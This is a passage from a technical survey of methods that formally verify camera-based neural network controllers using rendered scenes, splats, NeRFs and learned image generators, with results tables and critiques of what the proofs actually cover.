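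In 18 runs with a limit of 30 minutes, the exact version proved two scenes safe, found seven collisions and ran out of time on the other nine. The grouped version, which had no time limit, reached a verdict in all 18. It took 3 minutes for a scene with 36 edges, 28 minutes for one with 636, and 40 minutes for its longest proof, on a scene with 313. In the largest scene, which had 786 edges (286 triangles), the solver could not list all the images from the full starting cube, so Habeeb and colleagues proved only a quarter of the cube safe, in 16 minutes. From a different starting cube in the same scene, the tool found a collision after more than 45 minutes.

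### Interval images with depth

A year later, most of the same researchers replaced exact regions with interval images in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024). They compute these images without listing every possible picture of the scene.

The tool CAMVERIF handles one triangle at a time. A single triangle has only three corners, so its picture changes rarely as the camera moves, and it has few invariant regions. For each pixel, the tool records which colours the triangle can contribute and a range for its distance from the camera. If the triangle covers the pixel from only some positions, the tool extends the range to infinity and adds the background colour to the possible colours.

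The tool then merges these partial depth images. For every pixel, it finds the triangle whose largest possible distance is smallest and discards all triangles that are certainly farther away than that distance. The pixel's interval covers the colours of the triangles that remain.

Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a red triangle in front of a green one. At one pixel, the red triangle is always visible at a distance of 10 to 10.5 m, and the green one is at least 20 m away, so the pixel must be red. Another pixel, near the edge of the red triangle, can be red, green or the white of the background. The interval for each colour channel then runs from 0 to 255, so the interval image allows every colour at that pixel, including black and blue, although only three are possible.

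α,β-CROWN next determines which of the three commands the network could give for some image within the intervals. CAMVERIF moves the region in each possible direction and repeats the process, which produces a tree of regions.

If a moved region hits a triangle, the collision may be spurious. CAMVERIF traces the part of the region that collides back to the last step at which more than one command was possible. If there was no such step, every starting position follows the same route and the collision is real. Otherwise, the tool computes a narrower interval image for the colliding part alone. If the network can't give the command that leads to the collision, the collision is spurious. If it can give only that command, the tool continues tracing backwards. If several commands remain possible, the tool cuts the part into smaller cubes and tries again. After a set number of rounds it falls back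 on invariant regions, which makes the method exact in principle, although it may take a very long time.

### Larger scenes and what the proofs depend on

The second case study is a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. The table shows some of the scenes that CAMVERIF proved safe. The last column gives the number of commands that the interval images excluded, out of three for each region in the tree.

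| Scene | Edges | Distance | AIRVERIF | CAMVERIF | Commands excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple road | 39 | 10.5 m | 2 min | 3.2 h | 124 of 252 |
| Road with obstacles | 336 | 10.5 m | 17 min | 12 min | 24 of 36 |
| Road with more obstacles | 636 | 10.5 m | 28 min | 4.8 h | 121 of 435 |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | no result | 48 min | 23 of 36 |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m | no result | 64 min | 18 of 27 |
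| Warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | no result | 36 h | 81 of 654 |
| London street | 68,400 | 10.5 m | no result | 82 h | 0 of 1,209 |
| Second street map | 95,850 | 10.5 m | no result | 76 h | 5 of 1,191 |

AIRVERIF was usually faster than CAMVERIF on small scenes, taking less time in 12 of the 15 runs that both tools finished. On the simple road, CAMVERIF reported three spurious collisions and had to divide the region into as many as 240 pieces to rule them out. CAMVERIF's advantage is that it can process large scenes. It proved twelve scenes with more than 700 edges safe, while AIRVERIF finished none of them. In the scene with buildings, AIRVERIF spent over nine hours on 22 of the starting cube's invariant regions without completing the list, while CAMVERIF computed the cube's interval image in three minutes.

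The results for the largest scenes reveal little about the network. In the London street, the interval images never excluded a command, so the proof would hold for any controller that chooses among the same three commands, even at random. The proof shows that the street is wide enough for a drone to turn left at every step, ending about 6 m to the side, without hitting anything. The proof for the scene with buildings depends far more on the network, because the interval images left only one possible command at almost every step.

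A distant target makes verification harder than a large scene does. Habeeb and colleagues also tried five of the large scenes with the target 25.5 m away, and after 20 hours they had found neither a proof nor a collision in any of them.

The modelled loop is also much slower than the real one. In several scenes, the tree is a single chain of 12 regions over 10.5 m, so the drone moves almost a metre between images. The real quadcopter takes an image about every 33 ms. At the modelled speed of 1 m/s, it would take about 300 images over the same 10.5 m, and a verifier would have to handle each one.

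### Scenes made of soft blobs

Triangle scenes come from a designer or from map data, whereas Gaussian splatting learns a scene from photographs. It represents the scene as thousands of three-dimensional Gaussians, soft coloured blobs that each have a centre, shape, colour and opacity. AbstractSplat, which Li and colleagues published in March 2025, computes abstract images of such scenes. Unlike the triangle tools, it allows the camera to rotate.

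An ordinary splat renderer works in four steps. It converts each blob's position and shape to the camera's coordinates, then projects the blob onto the picture, where it becomes a soft ellipse with centre $\mu_i$. A matrix $\Sigma_i$, the covariance, describes the ellipse's width and tilt. The third step computes how opaque the blob is at a pixel $u$:

$$a_i = o_i \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (u - \mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (u - \mu_i)\big),$$

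where $o_i$ is the opacity at the centre. The fourth sorts the blobs from front to back and adds up their colours $c_i$, each dimmed by the blobs in front of it:

$$\text{pixel} = \sum_i a_i c_i \prod_{j \text{ in front of } i} (1 - a_j).$$

CROWN can bound most of these operations above and below with linear functions, including the division by distance. The inverse $\Sigma_i^{-1}$ and the sorting need special treatment.

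Inverting a matrix usually involves dividing by its determinant. For a long, thin blob, the determinant is the small difference between two nearly equal numbers, so slight uncertainty in those numbers changes it a lot. In one example from Li and colleagues, the entries of $\Sigma$ vary by at most 1.2%, but the determinant's upper bound is almost 50% above its lower bound. If the lower bound reaches zero, the inverse has no bound.

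AbstractSplat avoids dividing by uncertain numbers in the main calculation. It inverts a fixed matrix $\Sigma_0$ from the middle of the range and builds the other inverses as a Taylor series in the deviation $\Delta = \Sigma - \Sigma_0$:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \Sigma_0^{-1} - \Sigma_0^{-1}\Delta\,\Sigma_0^{-1} + \Sigma_0^{-1}\Delta\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\Delta\,\Sigma_0^{-1} - \dots$$

These terms need only addition and multiplication. If $q = \lVert \Delta\,\Sigma_0^{-1} \rVert$ is below 1, stopping after order $k$ leaves an error of at most

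$$\lVert \Sigma_0^{-1} \rVert\, \frac{q^{k+1}}{1 - q}.$$

AbstractSplat adds this error to the bounds. With $q = 0.2$ and the default of $k = 8$, the error is less than a millionth the size of $\Sigma_0^{-1}$. If $q$ is too large, the program splits the range of camera positions. In a small test, the bounds were 0.70 wide, compared with 1.22 for the usual method and a true spread of about 0.66, estimated by sampling.

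Sorting is hard to bound precisely because the ranges of two distances may overlap even when their order never changes. Li and colleagues give an example with two white blobs, whose opacities are 0.8 and 0.5 and whose distances are $x$ and $x + 1$. The blob with opacity 0.8 is always in front, so the pixel's brightness is always $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. But if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the distances lie in $[-1, 1]$ and $[0, 2]$. A method that uses only these ranges must allow for the possibility that either blob may be in front. It may then count the same blob twice, and it bounds the brightness between 0.6 and 1.2, where the upper bound is brighter than white.

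AbstractSplat never sorts. For each pair of blobs, it computes whether blob $j$ is in front of blob $i$ from the difference of their distances:

$$\text{pixel} = \sum_i a_i c_i \prod_j \big(1 - a_j\, \mathbf{1}[d_i > d_j]\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[d_i > d_j]$ is 1 if blob $i$ is farther away than blob $j$ and 0 otherwise. For ordinary rendering, this gives the same result as sorting. In the example, the difference $x - (x+1)$ is always −1, so the order is certain and the bound is exactly 0.9. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of blobs, so the program processes the image in small tiles and the blobs in batches.

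### How tight the splat bounds are

Li and colleagues measure tightness by the gap between the lower and upper colour of each pixel. With red, green and blue each on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is

$$\sqrt{(\overline{r} - \underline{r})^2 + (\overline{g} - \underline{g})^2 + (\overline{b} - \underline{b})^2}.$$

The gap is at most $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, the distance from black to white. At that value, the computation has not ruled out any colour for the pixel. The table compares the computed gaps with those found by rendering random views, which can only underestimate the true gap.

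| Scene | Camera movement | Image size | Parts | Time | Mean gap, computed | Mean gap, sampled | Largest gap, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | up to 0.5 m on each axis | 160×160 | 1 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 | 1.72 |
| Airport, another view | 0.001 radians | 160×160 | 1 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.64 |
| Street with pine trees | 2 m sideways | 72×72 | 10 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 | 1.73 |
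| Street with pine trees | 10 m sideways | 72×72 | 100 | 48 min | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| Street with pine trees | 10 m sideways | 72×72 | 200 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| Toy bulldozer | up to 0.2 m on each axis | 80×80 | 40 | 74 min | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.73 |

In the first airport view, the average pixel's computed gap is more than a third of the maximum and about nine times the sampled gap. At least one pixel has practically no bound. In the second view, a rotation of only 0.06 degrees makes the computed gap 20 times the sampled one. Li and colleagues attribute most of the slack to the repeated multiplications in the last rendering step.

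The largest gap is 1.73 in 10 of the 13 published runs, but loose bounds are not always the cause. A pixel's colour may really change from nearly black to nearly white when the edge of an object crosses it. For the bulldozer run in the table, sampling alone found a largest gap of 1.67. The mean gap is therefore the better measure of how loose the bounds are.

Cutting the camera's range into more parts helps only a little. For the 10 m movement, doubling the number of parts took 71% longer and reduced the mean gap by 13%. These figures understate the benefit for a proof because they describe the union of all parts, whereas a verifier can run the perception network on each part's narrower image separately.

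The scene model also affects how tight the bounds are. Thin blobs loosen them so much that Li and colleagues retrained the bulldozer scene with a penalty on thin blobs, which made the bounds visibly tighter. So an engineer can choose a scene model partly for how easy it is to verify, provided that it still matches the photographs.

They also compared AbstractSplat with CAMVERIF's interval images, using splat copies of two triangle scenes at 49 by 49 pixels. For a camera movement of 0.01 m in the London street, AbstractSplat took 105 seconds and CAMVERIF took 26 minutes. AbstractSplat is designed for graphics processors, which may explain part of the difference. The mean gap between the bounds was 0.11 for both methods. For a movement of 0.03 m, it rose to 0.32 for AbstractSplat and 0.14 for CAMVERIF.

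### From abstract images to a perception network

AbstractRender, an extended version presented by Li and colleagues at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, connects abstract images to perception networks. It covers splats and neural radiance fields, or NeRFs. A NeRF is a scene stored in a neural network that returns a colour and an opacity for any point in space. To compute a pixel, the renderer evaluates this network at many points along a line of sight.

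The points on a line of sight are always in the same order, so AbstractRender can blend them from back to front without comparing pairs. At each point it computes

$$\text{colour} \leftarrow a_i c_i + (1 - a_i) \cdot \text{colour}.$$

Each opacity now appears only in its own step, whereas the sum of products repeats it in many terms. In an example with five points, the bounds are 0.826 to 0.926, compared with 0.780 to 1.029 for the sum of products. Sampling found values from 0.831 to 0.922.

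The experiments cut the camera's path into short intervals. For each interval, AbstractRender computes an abstract image, and CROWN bounds the perception network's output on that image. Li and colleagues tested a classifier while the camera circled an object, and a pose estimator and an object detector while the camera moved over a limited range. "Sampled" is the share of intervals in which the network was correct on all sampled images.

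| Task | Object and scene type | Sampled | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | aeroplane, splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 h |
| Classification | car, splats | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 h |
| Classification | truck, splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h |
| Classification | aeroplane, NeRF | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 h |
| Classification | car, NeRF | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 h |
| Pose estimation | aeroplane, splats | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6.0 h |
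| Pose estimation | truck, splats | 37.6% | 22.2% | 5.2 h |
| Pose estimation | aeroplane, NeRF | 46.7% | 37.2% | 1.4 h |
| Pose estimation | truck, NeRF | 75.1% | 70.0% | 0.9 h |
| Detection | aeroplane, splats | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7.0 h |
| Detection | truck, splats | 47.2% | 42.4% | 6.1 h |
| Detection | aeroplane, NeRF | 92.2% | 80.4% | 2.0 h |
| Detection | truck, NeRF | 100.0% | 71.0% | 1.1 h |

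Abstract images of realistic scenes can be tight enough to prove properties of a standard network, such as the ResNet used for classification, but the properties are modest. A pose estimate can be off by up to 20% and still satisfy its property. The detector only has to report a box with enough confidence, even if the box does not surround the object.

The intervals are also short. For the aeroplane in the first row, Li and colleagues divided a circle of radius 40 m into 62,832 parts, so the camera moves 4 mm in each part. The proof covers a camera that stays exactly on this circle, at a fixed distance and height. If the height could also vary by a metre, in steps of 4 mm, there would be 250 times as many parts. At the published speed, the run would take more than six months instead of 19 hours.

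In their slides, Li and colleagues call this pipeline open loop, because the network's output does not affect where the camera goes next. They leave control for future work. CAMVERIF closes the loop, but with flat colours and three possible commands. A closed-loop proof with splats would need the reachable set to stay narrow enough to give useful image bounds.

### Light, moving objects and reconstruction error

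None of these scene models contains a light source. In CAMVERIF's formulas, each triangle has one fixed colour. Splats and NeRFs learn surface colours from photographs, so the shadows in the photographs become part of the surfaces. Splats can normally store colours that change with the viewing direction, as reflections do, but Li and colleagues use one fixed colour per blob for simplicity. They can vary the hue or saturation of a whole NeRF scene, and for a small change of hue in the bulldozer scene, the computed mean gap of 0.17 was close to the sampled 0.14. But a uniform change of colour can't reproduce the effect of the sun moving, which darkens some surfaces and brightens others.

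Both triangle tools model obstacles as stationary and the vehicle as a single point, so a proof that the vehicle misses a tree doesn't show that its rotors do. Habeeb and colleagues say they could extend the method to a vehicle with volume. AbstractSplat can let part of a scene move. In one test, it computed bounds for all images in which two trees stand up to a metre from their original positions. The same technique could represent a car or pedestrian whose position is uncertain, if someone decides in advance which objects may appear.

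The scene model still differs from the place it represents, and Li and colleagues state that their analysis assumes an accurate reconstruction. The signal-to-noise ratio they report for the splat model of the truck corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the brightness scale per colour value. For the airport, the error is about 11%, and the reference images came from a simulator, not a real camera. In the work of Julian and colleagues, deliberately chosen disturbances of less than 3% steered the taxiing aircraft off the runway. A proof about the reconstructed airport might therefore not hold even for the simulator.

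A verifier could allow for this by widening every pixel's bounds, but it would need the largest possible error at each pixel. Nobody can measure that error for a viewpoint from which no photograph exists. *QuantileGS* (2026) addresses the colour errors of splat renderings with conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error limits from a set of test images. These limits hold with a chosen probability if new views resemble the test images, so a proof that relied on them would give only a statistical guarantee.

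## Proofs that replace the camera with an image generator driven by random noise

Rendering a real runway requires a description of every crack, shadow and tyre mark on it. Katz and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network on pictures labelled with the aircraft's state, so that it can produce similar pictures for any state. This image generator serves as a surrogate for the camera in the control loop. A verifier can analyse it together with the controller because both are ordinary neural networks.

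Two pictures taken from the same state can differ, for example because the clouds have moved. A generator that received only the state could produce only one picture for each state. The generator is therefore given a few additional inputs, called latent variables. During training these are random numbers, and the generator learns to turn different numbers into different pictures.

### Training a generator against a second network

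Katz and colleagues use a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN, which consists of two networks with opposite aims. The generator $G$ turns a state $s$ and latent variables $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image $x$ and a state, and estimates the probability that the image came from the real camera. In the standard formulation, the two networks compete over a single quantity:

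$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x, s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(s,z), s)\big)\big].$$

The first average is high if the discriminator accepts real images, and the second is high if it rejects generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum and the generator's weights to lower it. "Conditional" means both networks receive the state, so the discriminator can reject a sharp, realistic picture that shows the runway from the wrong position.

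This training teaches the generator to match how often each kind of image occurs, but a proof depends only on which images are possible. Training penalizes the generator only slightly if it never produces some rare kind of image, yet the proof then does not cover that kind at all.

### From 128 pixels to four inputs

Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 taxiing images of 8 by 16 pixels and gave it two latent variables. If $C$ is the perception network followed by the steering law, the steering angle is

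$$\varphi = C\big(G(p, \theta, z_1, z_2)\big).$$

The verifier now has four inputs, the offset $p$, the heading error $\theta$ and the two latent variables, instead of 128 pixels.

The first version of the generator was a convolutional network that imitated the pictures from a flight simulator. It was hard to verify, so Katz and colleagues distilled it, which means they trained a smaller network to reproduce its pictures. The proof uses this smaller network, which has four layers of 256 units.

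The method divides the range of offsets (up to 11 m on either side) and headings (up to 30 degrees on either side) into 128 by 128 cells, each 17 cm wide and covering 0.47 degrees. For each cell, it computes a box of possible next states, allowing for all permitted latent values, and records every cell that the box touches. This produces a finite list of possible moves from cell to cell.

This list can support a proof without a time limit. The program starts with the cells of the starting set and follows all moves at each step. If one step leaves the set of occupied cells unchanged, every later step will too. Katz and colleagues started with offsets of up to 10 m and headings of up to 10 degrees, and the set eventually settled around the centreline. Every modelled aircraft from this starting set therefore ends up near the centreline and stays there.

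An aircraft that starts at the edge with its nose pointing outwards still leaves the runway before it returns. To prove that an aircraft never leaves, the program works backwards. It marks every cell beyond the runway's edge, then every cell from which the aircraft can move into a marked cell, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. A run of the modelled system that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway.

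The latent variables may take new values at every step, so the proof also covers runs in which the sky changes completely every second, although real clouds move more slowly. These additional runs make the property harder to prove but do not weaken the result.

### The range of the noise decides which images count

A verifier needs a bounded range for each latent variable. Katz and colleagues originally let both vary between −1 and 1, but pictures near those limits contained artefacts, which are faults of the generator that no camera would produce. They therefore reduced the range to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the original square of latent values. There is good reason to remove artefacts, but if some real image has a match only among the outer values, the reduction removes that match too.

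To measure such gaps, Katz and colleagues use a recall metric. For image generators, recall generally means the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real images with a generated image nearby}}{\text{all real images tested}}.$$

If a tenth of the test pictures were taken at dusk and the generator can produce only daylight, its recall is at most 90%, even if each of its pictures looks perfect. Katz and colleagues plot their generator's recall but don't give numerical values. Recall also depends on how near counts as "nearby", and it can't detect that the generator misses a condition if the test pictures miss it too.

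### Putting the whole loop into one network

The computed sets still grow at each step even when the generator has four inputs. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) attributes this growth to two causes and gives a remedy for each.

One cause lies within a single step, where the method of Katz and colleagues combines extreme steering angles with extreme headings, the same error as with the sliding spot. Cai and colleagues avoid it by composition, which means treating generator, controller and dynamics as a single function from the current state to the next:

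$$s' = f\big(s,\, C(G(s, z))\big).$$

The first attempt added the dynamics to the network as a final layer and gave the result to the verifier α,β-CROWN. This failed for taxiing because the equation for the heading contains the tangent of the steering angle. In the verifier's first, loose estimate, that angle could exceed 90 degrees, and the tangent has no bound near 90 degrees.

They then switched to nnenum, a tool that analyses ReLU networks exactly and returns star sets, which keep the relation between each starting state and its steering angle. They replaced each curve in the dynamics with its tangent line and added an interval for the largest deviation. This loses little precision on small sets. Within a starting cell, for example, the sine of the heading deviates from its tangent line by less than 0.00001.

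The other cause lies between steps. After each step the method rounds the reachable set up to whole cells, and the next step has to start from all of them. Unrolling reduces this error by applying the function twice or more before rounding:

$$s'' = f\big(s',\, C(G(s', z'))\big), \qquad s' = f\big(s,\, C(G(s, z))\big).$$

The second image needs its own latent variables, so the network for two steps has six inputs instead of four. The program still has to compute the set after one step, since otherwise it could miss a violation at that step.

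Cai and colleagues first compared the methods from a single starting cell. The old method reached 18 cells after one step and 55 after two. Composition alone reduced these counts to 13 and 40, and unrolling two steps reduced the two-step count to 25.

The effect on the full problem was similar. From the same starting offsets and headings that Katz and colleagues used, the reachable set settled at 661 cells with the old method, 383 with composition, and 240 with composition and two-step unrolling. The old method's set is 175% larger than the smallest.

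In this setting the old method already proved that the aircraft converges, so the new methods only made the final region smaller. They mattered more in two harder variants. When the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, only two-step unrolling could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. When the controller was less thoroughly trained, both new methods succeeded and the old one failed.

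Computing time rises steeply with the number of steps. Analysing all taxiing cells took 51 hours for one step and 3,955 hours for two, each summed across several machines. Cai and colleagues did not try three steps for taxiing.

### A car that has to brake in time

The second case study in the same paper has since become a standard benchmark. A car approaches a stationary vehicle and must stop before it hits it. The state consists of the distance $d$, up to 60 m, and the speed $v$, up to 30 m/s. They change according to

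$$d' = d - v\,\Delta t, \qquad v' = v - a\,\Delta t,$$

where $a$ is the deceleration and $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds. A camera image of 32 by 32 greyscale pixels goes into a convolutional network that estimates the distance. Further layers combine this estimate with the car's speed, which the controller receives directly, and choose the braking force. The generator takes the distance and four latent variables as inputs.

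Cai and colleagues divided the state space into 10,000 cells, each 60 cm by 0.3 m/s. They ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell and counted the cell as refuted if any of them had a collision. For the other cells, they looked for a proof with α,β-CROWN, which can process the dynamics because they are linear.

The last two columns of the results table refer to three-step unrolling. The transformer version uses colour images of the same size, with 3,072 values each, 24 times as many as the taxiing images.

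| Controller | Images per second | Refuted | Proved, one step | Proved, two steps | Proved, three steps | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

Because of rounding, the one-step method proved nothing at 20 images per second, not even for a car that is 60 m away and almost stationary. In the slowest row of cells, the car moves at most 1.5 cm between images. But if it starts at the near edge of its cell, it may cross into the next one, and the method must then assume it could be anywhere in that cell, including at its near edge. In the list of moves, the car can therefore advance one 60 cm cell every 0.05 seconds, or 12 m/s, and hit the obstacle after 100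 moves.

Unrolling and slower controllers both reduce this error because the car actually moves more between two roundings. With 5 images per second instead of 20, the car is slightly less safe, as the simulations refute 4.4% more cells, but the share of unresolved cells falls from 38.7% to 3.5%. The worst of the three controllers therefore has the most proved cells, so that number alone is not enough to compare them.

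The refuted cells reveal less about the network than their number suggests. A car that brakes at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, needs 56 m to stop from 30 m/s. At that deceleration, no controller could prevent a collision in about 31% of the state space, and the simulations refuted 35%. (This comparison assumes a realistic brake. The formula that Cai and colleagues print gives at most 0.013 m/s² for a controller output between 0 and 1, so it is presumably in scaled units.)

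The three-step analysis of the convolutional system took 374 GPU-hours, a figure Cai and colleagues mention when discussing the version with 10 images per second. Analysing the transformer took 3,609 hours. They warn that the time may grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Four variables at the same resolution would produce 100 million cells, which would take over 400 years on one GPU at the convolutional system's rate. Akinwande and colleagues later settled all the cells that remained open in the greyscale version.

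A limitation that is easier to miss is that the proofs cover only a narrow range of noise. During training, the four latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, so each lies between −1 and 1 about two thirds of the time. For verification, Cai and colleagues restrict each to ±0.01. A standard normal variable falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do so together about four times in a billion. Unless tiny changes in the noise alter the image drastically, the proofs cover little more than one picture for each distance, and almost none of the variation in appearance that the latent variables were meant to represent.

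### Steering without pauses between images

The results at different image rates raised the question of what happens as the gap between control steps shrinks to zero. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, analyse a taxiing aircraft whose controller adjusts the steering continuously. The generator, controller and cells are those of Katz and colleagues, but differential equations now describe the motion:

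$$\dot p = v \sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\varphi.$$

Tools for differential equations can't process a large neural network, and network verifiers can't process differential equations. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore replace the network in each cell with a linear formula and an error band:

$$A s + b + \underline{u} \;\le\; C(G(s, z)) \;\le\; A s + b + \overline{u}.$$

They fit $A$ and $b$ by linear regression. The formula has to hold wherever the aircraft may go during a time step, not only in its starting cell. To estimate that region, they simulate aircraft from the cell, draw a box around their start and end points, and enlarge the box. CORA, a program for differential equations, then computes all states the aircraft can pass through during the time step. If some lie outside the box, the program enlarges it and repeats the calculation.

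This method rounds to whole cells only at the end of a time step, however often the controller acts during that step. The earlier methods rounded at every control step. The table shows the share of cells from which the analysis found that the aircraft stays on the runway.

| Control steps per second | Share of cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
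| Continuous, wider error bands | 83% |

These percentages are not yet proven, because they assume that the error bands hold. To prove that, a network verifier has to check the inequality above for each cell. α,β-CROWN and nnenum reached no verdict for around 80% of the cells, even though ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues raised α,β-CROWN's time limit to 12 hours. Most of the remaining checks succeeded, but a few found violations about 5% beyond the band, so the researchers widened all bands by 10% and obtained the last row of the table. The rows for fixed control steps use the same bands, so they are not yet proven either.

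Better tools may have since removed this obstacle. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues planned to submit their queries to the annual verification competition, and eight tools have now settled all 60 instances of the competition's LinearizeNN benchmark, which contains queries of this form. A complete proof would still require checking each of the 16,384 cells.

### Choosing the latent values from real images

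Unlike a cGAN, a variational autoencoder has a built-in way to find the latent values that reproduce a given photograph. Its encoder compresses an image into a few latent variables, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training minimises the difference between the original and its reconstruction. A second term in the loss keeps the latent values close to a chosen probability distribution, so that similar images tend to have similar values.

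Parameshwaran and Wang use such a network to define image sets for a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator. Their framework, SEVIN, compresses greyscale images of 80 by 64 pixels into eight latent variables. To define the set of "right-turn images", for example, they encode the recorded images that belong to right turns. They keep latent points within two standard deviations of the mean, and form the convex hull $H$ of these points. They can also enlarge the hull slightly to include unusual cases. α,β-CROWN then checks that

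$$F(\mathrm{Dec}(z)) \in A \quad \text{for every } z \in H,$$

where $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the decoder, $F$ is the controller and $A$ is the permitted range of steering values.

They test five properties. Two, which they call safety properties, require only that the car steers to the correct side. The other three, called performance properties, require the steering value to stay between −0.4 and −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the image set. To cover variations in brightness and vertical motion blur, they add altered images to the data and train a new autoencoder for each level. The table shows how many of the five properties held for each of the two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18.

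| Images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 5 |
| Brightness 80 to 120% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 60 to 140% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 50 to 150% | not tested | 3 |
| Blur over 1 or 2 pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Blur over 3 or 4 pixels | 4 | 5 |
| Blur over 5 or 6 pixels | not tested | 5 |

All but one of the successful checks took less than a second. For the two safety properties under brightness changes, checking the controller directly on ranges of pixel values took 3 to 5 seconds, roughly ten times as long. The two methods cover different images, so they can be compared here only on speed.

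The properties are weaker than a requirement to steer correctly. In one passage, Parameshwaran and Wang label each image with the steering value recorded from the simulator's autopilot, but when they construct the hulls, they select the images for which the controller's own output lies in $A$. Under that definition, an image that calls for a right turn is left out of the right-turn set if the controller steers the wrong way on it. The check therefore shows only that the controller behaves consistently between images it already handles in the same way.

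The link to the original images is also incomplete. A theorem in the paper equates checking the controller on the decoded images with checking the combined network on the hull. This equivalence holds by definition and does not establish that the decoder can reproduce every recorded image. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that reconstruction hardly changes the controller's output and aim for a difference of about 1%. They describe the hull as an under-approximation because it comes from a finite sample and leaves out points far from the mean. They leave closed-loop verification to future work, so no result covers where the car ends up.

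### What a box of noise can and cannot mean

The main objection to these generators, raised by Akinwande and colleagues, is that the noise in a cGAN has no direct physical meaning, so a proof over a box of noise values does not cover any clear range of conditions. An engineer cannot translate a bound such as $-0.8 \le z_1 \le 0.8$ into an instruction that a pilot could follow, such as taxiing only in daylight.

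Such a box is likely to include impossible images. The generator is continuous, so the picture changes gradually as the inputs do. If one latent value produces a van ahead of the car and another produces a saloon, some value between them must produce a vehicle that is neither. The box may also omit real images because the training data lacked them, the generator failed to learn them, or their latent values lie outside the chosen limits.

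A proof still holds if the generator produces images that the real camera cannot, though these images can lead the verifier to report a failure that could never happen. But if the generator omits images that the camera can produce, the proof does not apply to the real camera, because the controller might fail on one of them.

Cai and colleagues accept this limit, writing that safety with the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world and that the method offers a kind of analysis beyond simulation and testing. They argue that a verifier can check "all images that this generator produces for 5 metres" because the condition is precise, while nobody can state mathematically what "all images with a car 5 metres ahead" means. This is a fair defence of using the method to examine a controller, but it gives no reason to expect the proof to hold for a camera. They add that wider latent ranges,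 more latent variables and sharper images would require better verifiers.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state what would have to be true for a proof to carry over. In the notation used here, with $P(s,e)$ as the camera's image from state $s$ in surroundings $e$, the condition is

$$\sup_{s,\,e}\; \inf_{z}\; \lVert P(s,e) - G(s,z) \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

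Every real image must lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of some image that the generator produces for the same state. The verifier must then cover all images within $\epsilon$ of a generated one. If the computed set contains the true state at one step, the verifier also covers the true image, and therefore the true action and the true next state. Ma and colleagues repeat this argument to show that the computed set contains the true state at every step.

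The condition is like requiring 100% recall over every image the camera could take, rather than over a sample. Ma and colleagues test it in experiments, which can reveal a violation but can't rule one out. The allowance $\epsilon$ also has to be small, because Julian and colleagues steered the taxiing aircraft off the runway with only slight pixel changes.

Ma and colleagues keep the worst case for the latent variables but use probability for the starting states. They draw $N$ starting states at random and verify each separately. If $V$ of them are proved safe, then with confidence $1 - \delta$ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

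$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

With 1,000 sampled states, all proved safe, this gives a lower bound of 95.7% at 95% confidence. The method avoids dividing the state space into cells, whose number grows rapidly with each added state variable, but it does not identify which untested starting states are unsafe. The guarantee also depends on the condition about the generator, and sampling more starting states provides no evidence for that condition.

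Akinwande and colleagues change the generator instead, replacing its random noise with physical quantities whose ranges an engineer can choose.

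## Proofs that replace the camera with an image generator driven by physical quantities

Two groups have built image generators without random noise, but they disagree about whether a proof needs latent variables. Geng and colleagues drop the latent variables, so their generator computes the image from the state alone. Akinwande and colleagues keep a latent variable but tie it to a measurable quantity, the height of the sun. Both groups call their generators world models, a term from reinforcement learning for networks that predict what an agent will observe.

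### One image for each state

The deterministic world model of Geng and colleagues takes two state variables and produces a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels. Training reduces the difference between each generated image and the camera's image from the same state, without using a discriminator.

If every pixel counted equally, the generator could reach a low average error by drawing the sky and the road well and the car ahead badly. The training therefore has two additions. A saliency-weighted loss gives more weight to pixels that change the controller's action. A control-consistency loss compares the actions themselves, $C(\hat I)$ for the generated image and $C(I)$ for the real one. The total is

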